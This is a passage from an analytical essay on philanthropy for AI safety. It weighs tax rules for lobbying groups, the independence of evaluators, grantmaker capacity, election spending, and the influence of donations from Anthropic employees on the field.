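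Longer grants should help people who have no other income. The professors in Myers and Tham's survey would give up only 7% of a grant to have it last another year, but most of them had tenure and would keep their jobs when it ended. Someone who has left a job loses their salary when the grant ends. On a six-month grant, they would have to start looking for work again after about three months.

A donor can offer a second year of funding without doubling the expected cost. Suppose Omar's salary is $100,000 a year and the donor promises to pay for a second year only if he makes good progress and can't find another funder or a suitable job. If there is a 25% chance that the donor will have to pay, the promise costs $25,000 on average. The donor still has to keep the full $100,000 available so that Omar can rely on the promise.

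Sometimes the applicant can reduce the risk without the donor's money. Hobbhahn paused his PhD, so he could have gone back to it. An employer may agree to a year's leave, or a university may hold a place until the following autumn. If Omar can keep his university post open, he may need only a year's salary to try the project. If it goes badly, he can return to work that the donor already considered half as valuable.

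## Gifts that other funders cannot or will not make

A group can do good work in a well-funded field and still be short of money because the field's funders can't or won't fund it. If a law, a conflict of interest or a lack of staff prevents them from giving, a donor who doesn't face the same obstacle is unlikely to displace them, so q in the displacement formula is low. If the funders looked at the work and thought it was bad, q is also low, but V may be low too.

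### Tax law

American law bans 501(c)(3) charities from supporting candidates. It also makes it harder for institutions to fund 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby freely. A private foundation such as Good Ventures can fund only nonpartisan work at a 501(c)(4) and must follow extra rules to do so, so most foundations give only to charities. Most donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't support much 501(c)(4) work either. Individuals can fund this work, but their gifts aren't tax-deductible.

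Lobbying has to do more good per dollar to make up for that loss, and how much more depends on the donor. Since 2026, Americans can't deduct the part of their giving that falls below 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves at most 35% of the rest. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000, which saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs $658,750. If the donor gives that sum to a 501(c)(4) instead, each dollar has to do about 1.5 times as much good. But someone with an income of $3 million who gives only $15,000 that year gets no deduction, so the two kinds of gift cost the same. State taxes and gifts of shares change these figures.

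An employer's match makes charity harder for lobbying to beat. If the employer adds a dollar to each dollar given to charity, and would otherwise have kept it, the match and the tax deduction together mean that lobbying has to do about three times as much good per dollar as charity. One Anthropic employee pledged half of their shares to 501(c)(3) charities, the most the company would match. They now think this may have been a mistake, because political gifts might do enough good to outweigh both the match and the deduction.

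### Evaluators that turn money down

An organisation that tests AI models is less credible if it depends on the companies that make them. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* METR said it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In early 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' staff.

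The problem grows as more of the field's money comes from AI shares. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, pointed out that the company's employees could be major donors to the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. An evaluator that refuses such gifts keeps its independence but has to raise money from fewer donors. If Chen is right about Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth, even the established funders aren't fully separate from the industry.

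A donor with no ties to an AI company can therefore offer an evaluator independent funding, which much richer donors with such ties can't. But the gift matters only if the evaluator needs the money. There is some evidence that METR needed more in 2025, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers would have given it $1.21 million of an extra $15 million, had that been available.

### Political reputation

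Politicians judge policy groups partly by who pays for them. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. So $100,000 can be worth more from one donor than from another. This applies mainly to donors whose names people would notice, and a $200 gift from a liberal teacher would not hurt a conservative think tank's reputation.

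Reputational concerns are a weaker barrier to giving than tax law, because funders can change their minds. In August 2024 Coefficient gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan 501(c)(4), and Good Ventures has since become willing to support more right-of-centre work. A donor who relies on an old list of what Good Ventures avoids may fund work that it would now support.

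### Small and urgent projects

In 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three people investigating grants and gave away over $140 million, or about $47 million each. If each of them could assess 50 proposals a year, their average grant would have to be about $930,000 to spend the money. A $50,000 proposal would take a fiftieth of an investigator's year but account for only about a thousandth of that investigator's share of the money. A large funder can therefore sensibly pass over such a project even if it would do twice as much good per dollar as a larger one. A donor who already knows the applicant has less to investigate and can fund the project.

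Some donors are also too small to give to certain groups. In 2026 ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000.

Deadlines create similar gaps. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totaling about $1.2 million, the smallest $63,000. Two of them, $500,000 to FAR AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, paid for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. The EU's AI Office wanted the results before it gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so a foundation that took six months to decide would have been too late.

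But a deadline doesn't prove that nobody else would have paid. FAR AI had raised more than $30 million the year before and might have started on the tests with its own money. In that case part of the grant, like the earmarked gift to Hawthorn, paid for whatever the recipient would otherwise have cut. Apart was trying to raise money for its own running costs that summer, so its grant is more likely to have paid for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

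### Too few people to assess proposals

In March 2026, Julian Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme heads and advisers raises the number to 70 to 90. If the 30 to 60 investigators direct $1 billion in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

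While Hazell worked at Coefficient, he regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that probably deserved money, because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused a call for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could look for projects themselves. The best evidence that a shortage of staff time holds back good work comes from Coefficient's technical team, which tripled its staff over about a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. By its own assessment, the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding nearly everything worthwhile, the extra $100 million should have gone to noticeably weaker projects. However, some of the new opportunities came from growth in the field.

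Funders can't quickly fix their staff shortage by hiring. Hazell says plenty of able young people apply, but few senior people are available to manage them, and funders are understandably slow to let newcomers direct millions of dollars. He also thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly.

A donor can help by assessing a project that no grantmaker has reached, but outsiders can easily get things wrong. In 2024 Michael Dickens, an independent donor and writer, reviewed 28 groups, most of them in AI policy, before deciding where to give. He used public information and didn't show the groups his drafts. Readers soon pointed out that he had missed MIRI's work with policymakers. He had also written that the Centre for the Governance of AI did far more technical research than policy research, when the reverse was true. Policy groups also keep some of their most important work confidential.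 Dickens thought that writing to 28 groups would take too long, but someone who had done similar reviews said a template and a spreadsheet made it quick. A donor considering only three groups should have time to write to each of them.

Prizes are another way round the shortage, because the funder pays for results and doesn't have to assess plans. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Prizes only work if judges can recognise success, which is possible for a narrow task such as reproducing a paper's main result but much harder for "a good AI policy". Contestants also have to support themselves until they win, so a prize does little for a researcher who can't afford to work unpaid.

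### The argument for funding lobbyists instead of researchers

In 2026 a donor adviser urged individuals to stop donating to AI safety research and to fund lobbying instead. The argument has four premises:

1. Research charities already have plenty of money.
2. Groups that lobby for AI safety have very little.
3. Another dollar of lobbying does more good than another dollar of research, because companies can ignore safety research until a law makes them use it.
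4. Large funders can't or won't pay for lobbying, but individuals can.

The adviser was setting up a service for donors interested in neglected areas, and so had a stake in the conclusion.

The adviser cited FAR AI's $30 million and the nearly $40 million that Coefficient gave to MATS as evidence that research is well funded. These totals are for two very successful groups and don't show what the next dollar would do at a smaller one. The adviser also found only three policy grants among the 158 AI grants that Coefficient listed for 2025. A reader immediately named five more policy groups that had received over $1 million each, and the adviser admitted that searching for the word "policy" wasn't a robust method. But all five appeared to be charities, so the correction didn't affect the claim about 501(c)(4)s.

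The adviser compared the more than $100 million that AI companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, the largest 501(c)(4) in AI safety. The industry's total probably includes lobbying on many subjects besides safety, but it is more than 300 times what the Action Fund spent, so the gap would be large even if only a tenth of it concerned safety.

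One reader accepted that lobbying groups were short of money but disagreed about why. Several charities that campaign on AI, such as Palisade Research and PauseAI, are also short of money, even though foundations may legally support them. The reader concluded that most large funders dislike advocacy. The adviser agreed that whether a group does research or advocacy matters more than its legal form, but still thought the shortage was worst among 501(c)(4)s. If the reader is right, a donor can support advocacy through a charity and keep the tax deduction.

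The claim that lobbying does more good has the least evidence behind it. The adviser's main example was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to certain other countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the yearly defence bill, but negotiators dropped it after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it. This suggests that a company's lobbying can work, but it doesn't show that another $100,000 on the other side would have changed the outcome. The value of lobbying also depends partly on research, because laws that require safety measures are of little use until somebody has developed the measures. The EU's AI Office, for example, was about to gain legal powers but lacked good enough tests to use them.

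The premise that other funders cannot support 501(c)(4) organizations is only partly true. Coefficient, a large funder, gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Companies can give too. Public First Action, also a 501(c)(4), had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

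### Lobbying and election spending

Much of the money raised for AI politics is spent on influencing who wins elections rather than on lobbying officials to support or oppose particular laws. A donor can fund either, but the channels have different rules.

| Recipient | What the money can do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | Whatever the candidate thinks will help most | About $7,000 per donor |
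| A super PAC, a committee that spends independently on elections | Advertise for or against candidates | It can't coordinate with campaigns |
| A 501(c)(4) | Lobby, and do some election work | Elections can't be its main purpose |

The election money grew quickly. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported on 14 October that AI safety groups and donors had spent $48 million on races in the 2026 elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found from official filings that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, had received no new donations in the third quarter. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, gives super PAC totals up to 6 November of $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation and $27.9 million from the industry's side. These figures overlap with Curi's, so the two sets can't be added together.

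Supporters of AI regulation, then, outspent the industry in elections, so a donor can no longer assume that all political work on AI safety is short of money. But a donor can learn very little about lobbying from these reports. Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million, but this total combines its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Public First Action's $80 million is also hard to interpret, because the group is tied to three political committees. Its affiliated committees had already spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, WYSU (2026) reported. A group could have millions for advertisements in October and still be unable to pay a second lobbyist in January. A donor should ask a 501(c)(4) how much it will spend on lobbying next year, and on which bills.

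The adviser also passed on, without having checked it, another expert's estimate that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The estimate predates most of this money and is probably too high for super PACs now.

The legal limit on direct gifts to candidates stops one rich donor from replacing many small ones. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that campaigns can also use this "hard" money more flexibly than super PACs can use theirs. But a direct gift can still achieve nothing. According to Mission Local, 45 Anthropic employees gave a total of $254,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed a state AI safety law. Bores lost, even though these gifts averaged about $5,600 each, not far below the limit.

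### When a funder has decided not to give

It is a bad sign if another funder rejected a project for its quality, but not if a legal obstacle prevented the grant. A donor should worry most if the funder thought the project was harmful, because a weak project only wastes the gift, while a harmful one can leave the field worse off than if the donor had kept the money. For instance, a campaign group that exaggerates may make politicians less willing to listen to anyone else who warns about AI.

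A harmful project is more likely to be funded when there are many independent funders. Suppose ten funders each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A donor who is the only person willing to fund something should find out whether the others couldn't fund it or thought it would do damage.

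It can be hard to tell which. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But a campaigner from another group that was hoping for Dickens's support warned him that PauseAI US was likely to do more harm than good. The lack of a grant is a serious warning if the campaigner is right, but no reason to doubt the group's work if Elmore is. Dickens thought the criticism was less serious than the campaigner did, and chose to give to PauseAI US.

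Dickens went further and, as a rule of thumb, avoided any group that Open Philanthropy had funded. He did this because he was about 80% confident that it had bad judgement on AI policy, not because of displacement. It seemed to him unwilling to support groups that openly made preventing extinction their priority or that opposed AI companies.

A critic replied that a funder's mistakes don't make everything it supports bad, since picking bad projects reliably takes as much knowledge as picking good ones. The critic would have been more sympathetic to a rule favoring neglected groups, because a group with a large backer needs other donors less. Dickens then said that Open Philanthropy's support was only weak to moderate evidence, and that it had hardly affected his decision because he had looked at what each group did.

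Such a rule can add little. Suppose 30% of policy groups follow the strategy a donor prefers, and a large funder supports 10% of those and 40% of the rest. A group with the funder's support then has only a 10% chance of following the preferred strategy, while a group without it has a 39% chance, barely better than the 30% the donor started with. The rule can therefore exclude groups without identifying good ones. It can also exclude the wrong groups. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Palisade Research, one of Dickens's five favourites, at around the time he published his review.

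### Coefficient's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, agrees that it should not make most of the decisions. In October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it gave four reasons why other donors were needed: Good Ventures passes up some excellent projects, policy groups need a variety of backers, other funders can notice what Coefficient misses, and the field has too little money.

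In giving its third reason, Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been supporting some of this work. The fourth reason, that philanthropists spent an estimated 20 times or so as much on climate change as on AI safety, is weaker because Coefficient's comparison doesn't show what another dollar would achieve in either field. Coefficient has also more than doubled its own AI safety budget since then.

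Many of Good Ventures' grantees don't want any single source to provide most of their money. When another donor gives such a group a dollar, Good Ventures can give it another dollar without exceeding that limit. This works like a one-to-one match (c = 1). If Good Ventures' next-best grant is 60% as good as a grant to the group, each outside dollar is worth 1.4 times V. If Good Ventures' share is already well below the limit, an outside dollar is worth only V.

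Coefficient concluded that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It has an interest in saying so, because it was inviting people who give at least $250,000 a year to take its advice, and it published no calculation that would let anyone check the range. The estimate may already include the matching effect, so a donor shouldn't multiply the two. Still, a funder has little to gain from saying publicly that its own last dollar does half as much good as someone else's, and the reasons it gives are believable.

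The advice is in some tension with the argument for it. Coefficient was already advising more than 20 donors. If most new donors follow its recommendations, they may fill gaps that Good Ventures leaves, but they won't catch mistakes by Coefficient's staff. A donor who wants to catch those mistakes has to choose at least some projects without Coefficient's help.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

Some critics fear that the new Anthropic fortunes will make the field less varied. They expect Anthropic's staff to fund technical research that helps the company make its models safer, and to neglect campaigns to slow or stop AI. Thousands of separate choices could lean the same way without any plan, because the donors work together, know the same people and own the same shares. In 2026, one critic predicted that money from Anthropic shares would supply over 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits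 within five years, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would admit error if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings also led to binding limits on Anthropic.

An Anthropic employee who owns shares responded to a related charge, that the shares bias staff decisions. They couldn't remember ever thinking about their shares when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought friends, colleagues and living in the San Francisco area distorted people's judgement far more. Another reader objected that people don't notice all their biases, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no strong reason to believe this account.

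The employee also said that giving up their shares would change little, because other staff would donate much larger sums to similar causes and so the employee would still have a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a reasonable defence of one person's choice, but it supports the critics' wider point. If staff share charitable aims and a reason to want the company to do well, their gifts are likely to have the same blind spots.

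Staff's political gifts so far don't fit the prediction that they would fund only technical work. Mission Local found that five employees gave $2.2 million to Public First. One employee gave $790,000 to another committee supporting Bores, and direct gifts to Bores bring the total to about $3.2 million. All of it supported people who want stricter rules for AI companies, which could cost Anthropic money. But Anthropic also favours some regulation and funds the same cause, and none of these gifts went to a group that wants to halt AI development.

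These sums are also tiny compared with the roughly $70 billion in the employee giving programme. Pollard reported that many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they have yet to make their main choices. Until then, a donor who wants to support a group that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to fund has to predict what they will do. That prediction is more reliable for a group that refuses their money than for one that expects not to be offered any.
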